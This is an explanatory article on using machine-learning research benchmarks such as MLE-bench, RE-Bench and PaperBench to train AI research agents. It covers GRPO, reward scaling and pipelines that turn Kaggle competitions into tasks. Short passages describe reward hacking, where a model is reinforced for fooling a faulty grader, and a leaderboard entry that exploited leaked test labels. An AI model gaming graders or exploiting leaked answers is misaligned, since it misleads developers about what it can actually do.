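# Machine learning research benchmarks as training environments for AI research agents

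## What makes a benchmark usable for training?

A machine learning research benchmark is a fixed set of research or engineering tasks, published with a scoring method, for measuring how well an AI system builds and improves AI systems. Examples include RE-Bench, PaperBench and MLE-bench, which consists of competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. A training environment also needs tasks and a way to score attempts, but the developer uses the scores to change the model. Developers can therefore use a benchmark released for evaluation to train the next AI research agents, either directly or as a template for similar tasks.

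In older reinforcement learning research, where a system learns from rewards for its own attempts, benchmarks and training environments were hardly separate. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), a software toolkit, put a collection of benchmark problems behind one interface, called each of them an environment, and had a website with a scoreboard for each. Researchers trained a program on a game and reported its score on the same game. With language models, benchmarks and training environments became separate, because a test question measures little if the model has already practised on it. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), a later collection of Kaggle tasks, was built to fill the resulting gap, since MLE-bench had varied tasks but no interactive environment for fine-tuning a model or running reinforcement learning.

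*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes a Kaggle competition in which entrants build a classifier that predicts whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, including rules that never appear in the training data. Suppose an agent has to improve a mediocre classifier for this competition. The *task* is the written instruction and the standard of success. The *workspace* is the isolated computer where the agent acts, which contains the labelled comments, the unlabelled test comments and the starting code. The agent is a language model inside a *scaffold* (many engineers say "harness"), the software that gives the model tools and memory and controls when it is called again.

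A *rollout* is one complete attempt. The agent might read the data, write a training script and fix an error in it. It might then check the classifier by holding out one rule at a time to mimic the unseen rules, retrain on all the data and save its predictions. The *grader* compares those predictions with labels the agent never saw and returns a score. Kaggle's own test labels are often unavailable, so MLE-bench splits each competition's training data into a new training set and a private test set. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, and the developer derives it from the score.

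None of this depends on whether a benchmark is used for measurement or training. NVIDIA publishes software for both, and its *Key Terminology* says the main differences are which tasks are used for each and the precautions against contamination, which is when test tasks leak into training.

### How a score changes a model

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A rollout contains thousands of tokens that the model chose. For each weight, the training program can compute which small change would have made those choices more likely. It adjusts the weights in that direction after a good attempt and in the opposite direction after a bad one. The rollout also contains error messages and program output, which the model did not write. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning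 Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the changes only from the agent's own tokens.

What remains is to decide how hard to push, and in which direction, for a given score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the method that much of the later work on research agents uses: group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an "advantage" relative to the rest of its group:

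advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the agent tries four times to improve the classifier. Three attempts fail and one succeeds, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58, and the success gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides by the group size when computing the deviation, as here. Software that divides by one less gives −0.5 and 1.5, which makes no practical difference. The update makes every token of the successful attempt somewhat more probable, including those in useless detours, and every token of the failed attempts somewhat less probable. GRPO also caps the credit an update gets for shifting a token's probability, so that one lucky group doesn't badly damage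 the model.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the weights do not change. The same happens if all four succeed, because the rewards again equal their mean. The model learns nothing from either group, though the attempts may have taken hours of computing time.

This is why difficulty matters much more for training than for measurement. A task that no current system can do is still useful in a benchmark, since it leaves room for later systems to show progress, but a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from it until it sometimes succeeds. The usual remedy is to leave such tasks out of the batch. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, keeps sampling until it has filled a batch with tasks on which the model neither always fails nor always succeeds. Hard tasks may even harm training. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of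 Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), two small mathematics models learned more from the easy and medium problems alone than from the full set, which also included problems they had failed eight times out of eight. The effect on research tasks could differ.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A formula in *CoScale-RL* (2026) helps explain this minimum. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of N attempts is informative, meaning it contains both successes and failures, with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 2%, a group of 8 is informative about 15% of the time, a group of 64 about 73% and a group of 128 about 92%. At p = 0.1%, even a group of 128 is informative only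 about 12% of the time.

At the other end, one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The likely reason is that the model has little left to gain. The task still provides a training signal, because at a 70% success rate a group of 8 attempts contains both successes and failures 94% of the time. Cai and colleagues rank tasks by the spread of rewards multiplied by the remaining headroom (one minus the mean reward). For all-or-nothing rewards, and ignoring the caps they put on each factor, that product peaks at a success rate of 25% and is about 0.137 at both 2% and 70%. The match with the interviewees' range is probably a coincidence, but it suggests that the two rules of thumb express the same trade-off.

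A success rate of zero can also mean that the task is broken. Anthropic warns in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that, with strong models, a task the agent never passes in 100 trials is more often a sign of a faulty specification or grader than of a weak agent.

*Sage-A1.5* (2026), which also trains on converted Kaggle competitions, uses an alternative to GRPO that weights the model's tokens directly by reward, without comparisons inside a group. Identical rewards then need not cancel out, but they still give no information about which of several approaches was better.

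### Four uses of the same package

Take the classifier package again: instruction, data, hidden labels, grader. A developer can do four different things with it.

The obvious use of a benchmark is measurement, which leaves the model unchanged. The agent attempts the task, the grader scores the result, and the score goes into an average that someone publishes or uses internally.

Reinforcement learning uses the same scores in updates like the one above. Training is now the main commercial use of such packages. An employee at an environment company told Barber and Denain that customers ask for training environments perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

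Supervised fine-tuning takes a shorter path. The developer collects attempts, from the model itself or from a stronger one, keeps the good ones and trains the model to imitate them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a recent case: its developers converted Kaggle competitions into tasks in the MLE-bench style in order to produce recorded attempts at data-science work. One good attempt is enough to train on, whereas GRPO needs several that differ, so fine-tuning suits tasks where good attempts are easy to get but a reliable grader is not. What it lacks is any lesson from failure. The DeepSeekMath researchers compared GRPO with a method that reinforced every correct answer equally and ignored the wrong ones, and GRPO did better. Zhou and colleagues found something similar on machine learning tasks. Their smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, won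 medals in 13.6% of 22 Kaggle competitions; after it imitated 60 attempts by a much stronger model the rate was still 13.6%, and after reinforcement learning it was 22.7%. (That is three competitions against five, so the gap is suggestive and no more.)

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) uses one collection of 5,758 tasks for training, search and evaluation. It shows that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both minimise the average of −w(s) · log g(p), where g(p) is the probability the model gives to a program p, s is the program's score, and w turns the score into a weight. Fine-tuning gives high-scoring programs a positive weight and drops the rest. In reinforcement learning, the weight varies with the reward and can be negative.

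The fourth use is search. A program asks the model for many versions of the classifier, scores each, has the model revise the promising ones, and returns the best. The program uses the scores to choose which versions to keep, and the model's weights never change. Cai and colleagues regard this as the weakness of search, because an agent that has made thousands of attempts is no better at the next task than it was at the first. The advantage is that anyone who can call a model can do it, without access to the weights. The same is true of tuning the scaffold's prompts and tools against the scores, another use listed in NVIDIA's *Environments*. A developer can also save the records of a search and train on them afterwards, as the Frontis-MA1 team does.

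### What training needs beyond measurement

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025) gave three conditions for an environment: one can start a new attempt, make many attempts, and have each rewarded automatically. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei goes further and equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to create an environment. Wei lists five things that make a task trainable: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked within seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the score tracks quality closely, and the score ranks solutions by degree. Wei thinks nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four. Machine learning research benchmarks don't fit the list neatly, because checking a solution often means training a model.

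The most obvious problem is that these benchmarks have too few tasks for training. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks a great start for measuring an agent. MLE-bench has 75 competitions, and MLRC-Bench, built on research competitions from machine learning conferences, has seven. DeepSeekMath, by contrast, used about 144,000 questions for GRPO training. A model trained on a few dozen tasks can get good at those and little else, and those tasks are no longer a fair test of it. Developers therefore need many tasks for training and a separate held-out set for testing, and a small benchmark can hardly provide both.

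Speed also matters. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 196 seconds for one execution of an agent's code on their MLE-bench tasks. With four attempts per group and up to 20 steps per attempt, one group on a single task can take more than four hours of execution time. This is a nuisance for a one-off measurement but a much bigger problem for training, which needs thousands of groups.

Partial credit matters because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. A developer can often score the same classifier task as pass or fail or on a graded scale. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reports results both ways on a suite that includes image classification, with a supplied baseline as the pass mark. Zhou and colleagues give an attempt up to 0.1 for keeping to the required format, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median human entrant, and a further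 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for reaching the bronze, silver and gold thresholds. Suppose four well-formatted attempts at the classifier end in a crash, a valid but poor entry, an entry just above the median, and a bronze medal. The rewards are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the advantages are about −1.50, −0.12, 0.35 and 1.27. If only format and gold counted, all four would score 0.1, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. When Zhou and colleagues tried such a reward on their largest model, it won medals in three competitions (13.6%), compared with six (27.3%) under the stepped reward. Cai and colleagues get a smoother scale by using the human leaderboard, so an entry that would rank 300th of 2,000 scores 1 − 300/2,000, or 0.85.

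The last requirement, which Barber and Denain's interviewees put first, is a grader that withstands optimization. When a benchmark is used for measurement, occasionally passing a bad attempt adds a small error to an average, but in training the mistake gets reinforced. The GRPO formula gives rare mistakes especially large weight. If the grader correctly fails 63 of 64 attempts and wrongly passes the other, that attempt receives an advantage of about 7.9, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever fooled the grader. Over thousands of updates, this produces reward hacking, in which the model scores highly without doing the work the task was meant to require.

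### Score target and training material

A public suite can speed up AI progress in two ways. The first is as a *score target* for researchers, who try different data, scaffolds and training methods, and keep what raises the score. Anthropic describes evaluations as giving teams "a hill to climb" and as defining metrics that researchers can optimize against. Researchers don't have to train on any of the suite's tasks to use it this way, and a handful of good tasks may be enough.

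When the suite serves as *training material*, a model learns from attempts at its tasks and the resulting scores, and the requirements on quantity, speed, partial credit and robustness apply in full. They also apply to search, because a search program acts on each score. A training set can rely heavily or only loosely on the published suite. Zhou and colleagues used 60 MLE-bench tasks as seeds for their training set and kept the 22 easiest for testing. The training sets for Frontis-MA1 and Sage-A1.5 exclude every competition that overlaps with MLE-bench and use tasks built from other sources, so they share mainly its format and scoring method.

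In practice the routes overlap. NVIDIA's catalogue of training environments lists improving results on named benchmarks as the value of several entries. The K2-Horizon developers matched their training tasks to the setting they would later use to evaluate the models. In cases like these, the training environment exists to improve the public score, and it is not obvious which route deserves the credit.

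The effect of releasing a benchmark suite is the difference between the progress that followed and the progress that would have happened without it. One way to divide this effect is to attribute to the training route any progress that would disappear if developers could still report scores on the suite but could not train or search on its tasks, its graders or copies of them. The progress attributed to the score-target route is whatever would disappear if developers could train on all of these but nobody published or compared the results.

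## What do MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench contain, and why were they released?

OpenAI released MLE-bench in 2024 and PaperBench in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released RE-Bench in 2024. Anyone can download the tasks and graders of all three, so developers already have most of what they need to train on them. But OpenAI and METR designed the tasks and graders for measurement, which limits their value for training.

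### MLE-bench: Kaggle competitions with hidden labels

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) contains 75 Kaggle competitions, with tasks ranging from identifying cacti in aerial photographs to finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions and dropped the "community" ones, which Kaggle vets less strictly. They screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to current machine learning work and for grading they could reproduce. They estimate that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the 75, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten hours for 15, not counting the time the models take to train. Seven further competitions form a development set, so that people can tune an agent without using the test competitions.

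Each competition comes with a description copied from its website, a dataset, a grading program and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. Where MLE-bench creates a test set from the training data, it usually holds out 10% of that data. The grading program scores the agent's file of predictions with the competition's own metric and finds where that score would have placed on the human leaderboard. The top 10% earn at least a bronze medal in a competition with 1,000 or more teams, as do the top 40% in one with fewer than 100. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn any medal. When Chan and colleagues checked, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions, the number needed for a perfect score.

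Human entrants can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. An MLE-bench agent can query a validation server as often as it likes, but the server only reports whether the file is valid, so the agent has to estimate its own score by holding out some of its training data. The developer can still use reinforcement learning, because it has the grader and the hidden labels and can score the finished attempt. The lack of scores matters more for search, since a search program that follows the rules has to choose between versions using the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong. With AIDE, a scaffold that searches through a tree of candidate programs, the number of medals sometimes fell during a run because AIDE had picked the wrong version as its best.

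At launch, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won medals in 16.9% of competitions with the AIDE scaffold. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1%. The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-4o, an older model, won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds, and they tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, though the agent had 24 hours.

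### RE-Bench: seven tasks with a running score

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) is much smaller, with seven tasks that are closer to the daily work of an AI company. In one, the agent has to speed up a small GPU program that computes running sums, and in another, a script that fine-tunes a language model. In a third, it has to repair a language model whose embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) are in the wrong order. The other four tasks are to build a text model without using division or exponentiation, to turn GPT-2 into a chatbot with reinforcement learning, to predict the best settings for a training run from much smaller runs, and to write a scaffold that lets GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in Rust.

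Every task has a scoring rule, a starting score and the score of an official solution. For the GPU program, the score is the natural logarithm of the runtime in milliseconds. The starting version takes 4.76 ms and scores 1.56, and the official solution takes 1.6 ms and scores 0.47. Halving the runtime lowers the score by about 0.69, however fast the program already is. The repair task uses log(loss − 1.5), where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The official solution reduces the loss from 10.5 to 2.8, which lowers the score from 2.2 to 0.26. Subtracting 1.5 gives more weight to later improvements, so a small reduction in loss lowers the score about seven times as much at 2.8 as at 10.5.

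*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) points out that on most of these tasks the agent can call the scoring function while it works. It can change something, see the true score and decide what to try next, which is what a search program needs. The task of predicting the best settings is presumably an exception, since an agent that could look up the score would not have to predict anything.

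### PaperBench: replicating papers from scratch

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues chose 20 of the papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, selected for special presentation in 2024. The agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code itself, including one script that runs the experiments. It may browse the web but not look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs for using forbidden pages.

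When the agent finishes, the benchmark software copies the agent's work to a fresh machine and runs the script there. This separates results that the code produces from numbers that the agent typed in. An AI judge then grades the result against a rubric, a tree of criteria that the agent never sees. Each criterion at the bottom of the tree is pass or fail, and each score higher up is a weighted average of the scores below it. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these pass-or-fail criteria. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the paper it covers.

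Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score at launch, 21.0%, compared with 13.2% for OpenAI's o1. The two models' order reversed when Starace and colleagues used another scaffold, which kept agents from stopping early and prompted them to work step by step. With it, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%.

Given enough time, people did better than either. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. In the earlier RE-Bench, agents also started ahead of human experts but fell behind over longer periods.

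### What they lack as training sets

| Suite | Tasks | Score | Time and hardware per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75, plus 7 for development | The competition's metric, converted into a medal | 24 hours, one A10 GPU |
| RE-Bench | 7 | Runtime, loss or success rate, usually visible to the agent | No common limit in METR's task notes |
| PaperBench | 20, plus 2 for development | Weighted share of rubric criteria met | 12 hours at launch, one A10 GPU |

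MLE-bench is hard to use for training because it requires so much computing and storage. One 24-hour attempt at each of its 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU hours. A single pass of GRPO with groups of eight would take 14,400 GPU hours, not counting the computing needed to run and update the model. The datasets take up 3.3 terabytes. In the *MLE-bench* repository, OpenAI suggests that anyone without the resources for the full set use only the 22 easiest competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite, which take up 158 gigabytes.

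Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour attempt at one PaperBench paper by o1 costs about $400 in model fees, plus $66 for the judge. Eight attempts would have cost about $3,700, though a developer training its own model would spend less because it doesn't pay retail prices. They also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge only reads the code and nobody runs it. Grading costs about $10 per paper, and the agent needs no GPU. For o1, however, scores on Code-Dev correlate only weakly with scores on the full version, at 0.48. A model trained on Code-Dev could learn to write code that looks right but doesn't work.

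RE-Bench's scores can take much less time to obtain. The fine-tuning script takes between one and a half and five minutes to run, and the GPU program takes milliseconds. The scores are in different units, but this isn't a serious obstacle for GRPO, which divides by the spread within each group. On four of the seven tasks lower is better, so the developer only has to reverse the sign for those.

The shortage of tasks is harder to fix. A model trained on PaperBench would practise on only 20 projects. Starace and colleagues argue that the benchmark is larger than it looks, because each paper has hundreds of separate requirements to test. Having more criteria makes the score more precise, but it helps less with training because all the criteria for a paper apply to the same project.

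Medals are also a crude reward. In the cactus competition, 150 human teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so an agent that scores 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the entries but wins no medal (*MLE-World*, 2026). In the same experiments, one method won twice as many gold medals as another but placed lower on average. The MLE-bench package also contains the underlying metric and the leaderboard position, so a developer can use either as the reward instead, as Cai and colleagues do in AceGRPO.

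### Scores since launch

Medal rates on MLE-bench have roughly quadrupled. As of April 2026, the top entry on the public leaderboard in OpenAI's repository, an ensemble of four models called Disarray, had a medal rate of 77.78%. The leaderboard flags Disarray because its makers report that it exploits leaked test labels. The best unflagged entries, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, had 61.33%.

OpenAI introduced the leaks by mistake when it prepared the data. In a competition based on requests for free pizza, for instance, one field names the person who gave the pizza, which reveals the outcome. OpenAI lists four competitions in which files available to the agent reveal answers. These four can add at most 5.3 points to an agent's medal rate, so the leaks alone cannot explain Disarray's 16-point lead. The leaderboard has since stopped accepting entries, and *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning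 Engineering Systems* attributes the pause partly to concerns about fairness.

In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a medal rate of 70.7% within the standard 24 hours, equal to the best earlier result obtained without feedback from the test set. With 48 hours, their agent reached 76.0%, or 57 medals. They ran each version once, and the difference is only four medals, so some of it may be luck.

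Comparisons with the launch score of 16.9% need care. Chen and colleagues used an A100, a much more powerful GPU than the original A10. Their agent also searches the web for methods. *Assembling Insights* warns that such searches can turn up the winning write-up of the competition an agent is attempting, and the original rules forbade agents to view solutions online. Scaffolds also still affect scores. The *MLExpert* project (2026) trains a model on other Kaggle tasks and keeps MLE-bench Lite as its test. In the project's tests, a small model called Nex-N2.5-mini had a medal rate of 47.0% with the project's own scaffold and 36.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool. Even so, hardware, web access and scaffolds seem unlikely to explain most of a rise this large without much better models.

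The results have also become more predictable. *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent released in August, won a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 competitions. Chen and colleagues report an average medal rate of 70.2%, or 158 medals in 225 attempts. That is only four fewer than the 162 it would have won if every run on those 54 competitions had earned a medal. So on at least 71 of the 75 competitions, the three runs either all won a medal or all failed to. A developer who trained such an agent with GRPO and rewarded only medals would get almost no training signal from groups of three runs.

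OpenAI continued to use parts of its two benchmarks, MLE-bench and PaperBench. The system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, lists a 30-task version of MLE-bench and a 10-paper version of PaperBench under the heading "AI Self-Improvement". PaperBench's launch scores come from models that are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### The makers' reasons

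MLE-bench and PaperBench both warn that AI research agents could accelerate AI development dangerously. MLE-bench's ethics statement says that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the most capable models much faster than human researchers do. If innovations arrive faster than people can understand them, developers might build models capable of catastrophic harm before they know how to control them. PaperBench's impact statement warns that companies could introduce models with little time for risk assessment or safety work. Both papers also expect benefits, including faster research on AI safety.

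MLE-bench and PaperBench both argue that people need to be able to measure this danger. Both suggest using their benchmark in the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Chan and colleagues hope MLE-bench will make acceleration inside AI companies more visible. METR similarly presents RE-Bench as an example of how to test for dangerous capabilities and decide what precautions they require.

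This is a good argument for having such benchmarks, but neither statement mentions that developers might train agents on the tasks. Elsewhere in their paper, Chan and colleagues consider models that have already seen Kaggle material, but as a threat to the accuracy of the scores. They rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed (8.4%, compared with 8.5% for the originals). METR did anticipate that developers might train on its tasks, and informally asks people not to train frontier models on them.

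The statements also contain little about score targets. Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench partly to support "research into the agentic capabilities of language models". Some of that research consists of building agents that score higher, which is the acceleration they warn about.

In defence of the releases, the competitions and papers were already public, and a few dozen slow tasks must have looked like poor training material. But the releases turned the competitions and papers into clean, automatically graded packages that others could copy.

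Chan and colleagues also predicted that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. Agents now win medals in more than two thirds of the competitions, but the evidence on other tasks is mixed. Chen and colleagues also tested their agent on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to turn a raw language model into a useful one. It averaged 30.7, better than several agents built on stronger models but below the 51.1 averaged by versions of the raw models that their own developers had tuned. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real research often has none of the things a Kaggle competition supplies, such as a clear problem, tidy data and a metric.

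Some later benchmarks are openly offered for training. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks from 51 papers and proposes using them for reinforcement learning. An AI pipeline extracts a research question from each paper, finds the code that answers it and runs that code as a check, so people only have to do a light review. This is far quicker than spending several weeks writing a rubric, and Kon and colleagues present it as a way to produce training data at scale. At launch, the best agent got everything right, including working code, on only 0.5% of the tasks where Kon and colleagues ran the code, well below the 2–3% that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. It earned about 20% on design, implementation and conclusions when Kon and colleagues scored these separately, so a developer would probably have had to train on partial credit.

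## How are Kaggle competitions turned into training environments?

Kaggle competitions are easy to convert in bulk because the organisers have already written a problem statement, collected data, chosen a metric and ranked the human entries. The test labels and a program to score entries without Kaggle's website are usually missing. OpenAI's engineers supplied both by hand for MLE-bench. Newer projects use language models for this, and the largest has produced thousands of tasks.

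### From competition page to task package

That largest collection is OpenMLE-Gym, the set of 5,758 tasks behind *Frontis-MA1*. Its competition pipeline starts from Meta Kaggle, Kaggle's public catalogue of competitions. It first screens competitions by leaderboard length, licence and rules, and removes any that also appear in MLE-bench.

Suppose the next candidate is the competition about Reddit comments that break a rule, with 2,000 labelled comments. The pipeline downloads and unpacks the files, lists them, and reads the column names, data types and a few sample rows. A language model then writes the task description from this information and Kaggle's records of the problem, the metric and the submission format.

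Next, the model writes a program called prepare.py, which splits the labelled comments into the same training and test sets every time it runs. The program puts the training comments, the unlabelled test comments and a sample submission in a public folder. It puts the test labels in a private folder, which the agent cannot open.

A careless split between training and test data can change the task. The Reddit competition is meant to test classifiers on unseen rules, but if prepare.py picks 200 comments at random, the rules in the test set will almost certainly appear in the training set too, making the task easier than it was for the human entrants. The program should instead hold out every comment about a particular rule. Chan and colleagues made decisions like this for MLE-bench one competition at a time. They kept all of a patient's data on the same side of the split in a lung disease competition,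 and held out the last seven days of purchases in one on fashion recommendations. In a taxi fare competition, 10% of the training data would have been over 5 million rides, so they held out 9,914, the size of the original test set. In an automatic pipeline, the language model has to identify and handle these problems itself.

The model then writes metric.py, which compares an entry with the hidden labels and returns a single number. The pipeline tests it by scoring the sample submission. If either program fails, the model is given the error and tries again, up to a limit. The pipeline discards any competition that still doesn't work.

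This test shows that the metric program runs, but not that it is correct. A program that averaged the scores wrongly would still return a number. Chan and colleagues went further and checked that the sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets, and that gold-medal submissions got results consistent with the human leaderboard.

Finally, an AI judge reads the whole package, including sample rows from both folders. It rates whether the task is valid and suitably difficult, whether the data is clean and sufficient, and whether the task makes real use of the original files. The judge is meant to catch problems such as leaked answers, wrong labels and targets that a trivial rule can predict. OpenMLE-Gym keeps only tasks the judge marks "recommended" and drops those marked "conditional".

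Some of the tasks in OpenMLE-Gym are probably faulty. *MLExpert* describes a similar pipeline, the Kaggle-MLE Factory. Human reviewers checked the 160 tasks it produced and rejected six, or nearly 4%, for unresolved problems with the labels or the scoring. At the same rate, about 84 of the 2,240 competition tasks in OpenMLE-Gym would be faulty, though its AI judge may have caught some of these.

### What the agent can do and see

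Reinforcement learning researchers describe an environment by its state, actions, transitions, observations and rewards. In OpenMLE-Gym, the *state* is the task description, the public data, the hidden grader, the time and compute budget, and the current contents of the workspace. An *action* is a complete program, submitted with a request for hardware, such as one GPU for an hour. In the *transition*, an isolated machine runs the program on the public data and passes any valid submission to the grader. The *observation* includes the score, logs, error type, running time and any files the program wrote. The *reward* comes from the grader's score.

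The report distinguishes six outcomes: success, a crash, an empty program, a missing submission file, a file the grader cannot score, and a timeout. The agent needs to know which one occurred, because a classifier that trains well but writes the wrong column names needs a different fix from one that runs out of time. In one logged job, an agent wrote a program to detect brain tumours in scans and gave its loss function an option the installed software did not support. The program crashed after 12 seconds and received no score, but the report identified the faulty line and the unsupported option.

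In *MLE-Dojo*, the agent can take five actions: request information about the task, test code, run code and submit the result, look up its history, or start again. Each submission returns the raw score and the position on the human leaderboard, whereas on MLE-bench the agent only learns whether its file is valid. An agent that has learned to rely on true scores could therefore struggle on MLE-bench. Frontis-MA1 runs its MLE-bench tests through the same kind of sandbox as its training, but removes the official score from the feedback the model sees.

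The number of steps an agent can take also varies. MLE-Dojo's own tests allowed 15 steps per task. *MLExpert* allows up to 3,000 steps in 12 hours, and its model can return to an earlier version of its code or mark a result as untrustworthy.

### Putting different metrics on one scale

One competition may measure accuracy, where higher is better, while another measures the error in a predicted price, where lower is better. A developer who trains an agent on both needs rewards that are roughly comparable.

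*MLE-Dojo* uses *leaderboard rank* as the reward, with the same formula as Cai and colleagues: 1 − (position ÷ number of human entries). If a competition has both a public and a private leaderboard, the reward is the average of the two results.

*MLExpert* bases rewards on *medal thresholds*. An error caused by the model earns −1.0, and a run that produces nothing the grader can score for any other reason earns −0.6. A valid entry earns −0.4 without a medal, 1.0 with a bronze or silver medal, and 2.0 with a gold medal. The reward for a valid entry then rises by 0.2 if the entry is better than the previous valid one in the same run, or falls by 0.2 if it is worse.

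*Frontis-MA1* uses *normalized scores*. It first reverses the sign of any metric where lower is better, and then computes

reward = ((score − worst) ÷ (best − worst))^α

with the fraction limited to between 0 and 1. The worst and best scores could come from the leaderboard or from the limits of the metric, but a model's attempts often fall in a much narrower range. Frontis-MA1 therefore uses a range that moves as the model improves. The top is the best score so far, including the current group of attempts. The bottom is the 16th-best score, lowered by a quarter of the gap between the two.

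Suppose the Reddit competition has 2,000 teams, so the top 200 earn at least bronze. Suppose also that its metric is AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random rule-breaking comment above a random acceptable one. The best score so far is 0.915 and the 16th best is 0.895. The gap is 0.020, so the bottom of the range is 0.895 − 0.005 = 0.890. With α set to 1, an entry that scores 0.900 earns (0.900 − 0.890) ÷ 0.025 = 0.4. Four attempts might then receive these rewards, leaving out *MLExpert*'s adjustment of 0.2:

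| AUC | Position | Leaderboard rank | Medal thresholds | Moving range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.780 | 1,700th | 0.15 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.900 | 600th | 0.70 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.910 | 180th | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.915 | 90th | 0.955 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The medal thresholds give the two weaker attempts the same reward, although one beat 1,100 more teams than the other. *MLExpert* also uses the reward directly as the weight in the update, without comparing attempts in a group, so a decent entry just below bronze makes the model less likely to repeat what it did. Leaderboard rank separates all four attempts, but it depends on how close together the human scores are. It also needs a leaderboard, which a task built from an ordinary dataset doesn't have.

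The moving range affects training through its cut-off at 0. Stretching the scale changes nothing by itself, because GRPO already divides by the spread of rewards in a group. With the raw AUCs as rewards, GRPO would give the four attempts advantages of about −1.72, 0.43, 0.60 and 0.69. The first attempt is so poor that the other three all get positive advantages. On the moving range it would have scored −4.4, but the cut-off raises this to 0, and the advantages become −1.43, −0.39, 0.65 and 1.17. The model now learns to prefer the two best attempts to the mediocre second one.

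In practice, Frontis-MA1 replaces the GRPO formula with one that strongly favours the best attempt, because a search for a good program only needs to find one:

advantage = exp(β × reward) ÷ (average of exp(β × reward) over the other attempts) − 1

The training program chooses β separately for each group so that the weight is always equally concentrated. For the four attempts above, the advantages are about −0.99, −0.92, −0.03 and 6.9, so training reinforces almost only the silver-medal attempt. With the raw AUCs, the best attempt would get about 6.6, so the moving range makes little difference here with this formula. The Frontis-MA1 team reports better training with the two changes together than with its previous reward, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

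### From 75 tasks to 5,758

At least two engineers screened each of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. *MLE-Dojo*, released in 2025, reused 68 of them, added 74 from the DSBench benchmark and prepared 75 more from Kaggle. After duplicates were removed, just over 200 remained, with 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. Its developers still reviewed about 600 candidate competitions by hand.

*MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a competition by starting with a dataset shared on Kaggle. One AI agent proposes up to three prediction problems that the data could support. For instance, a table of hospital patients might be used to predict the length of a stay or the chance of readmission. A second agent writes the split, the metric and the description, and a third rewrites everything in a standard format.

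The pipeline then checks each task in three ways. Ordinary programs check the files, an AI reviewer looks for unclear instructions and leaked answers, and a test agent gets up to ten steps to attempt the task. The agent has to beat a trivial solution, and the score has to reflect the quality of the method. This last check goes further than OpenMLE-Gym's test on a sample submission, and it matters more for tasks with no human entries. The pipeline generated 807 tasks from 300 datasets, and 606 of them, from 224 datasets, passed every check. Each task cost about 78 cents and took seven minutes to prepare, not counting the test agent's attempt.

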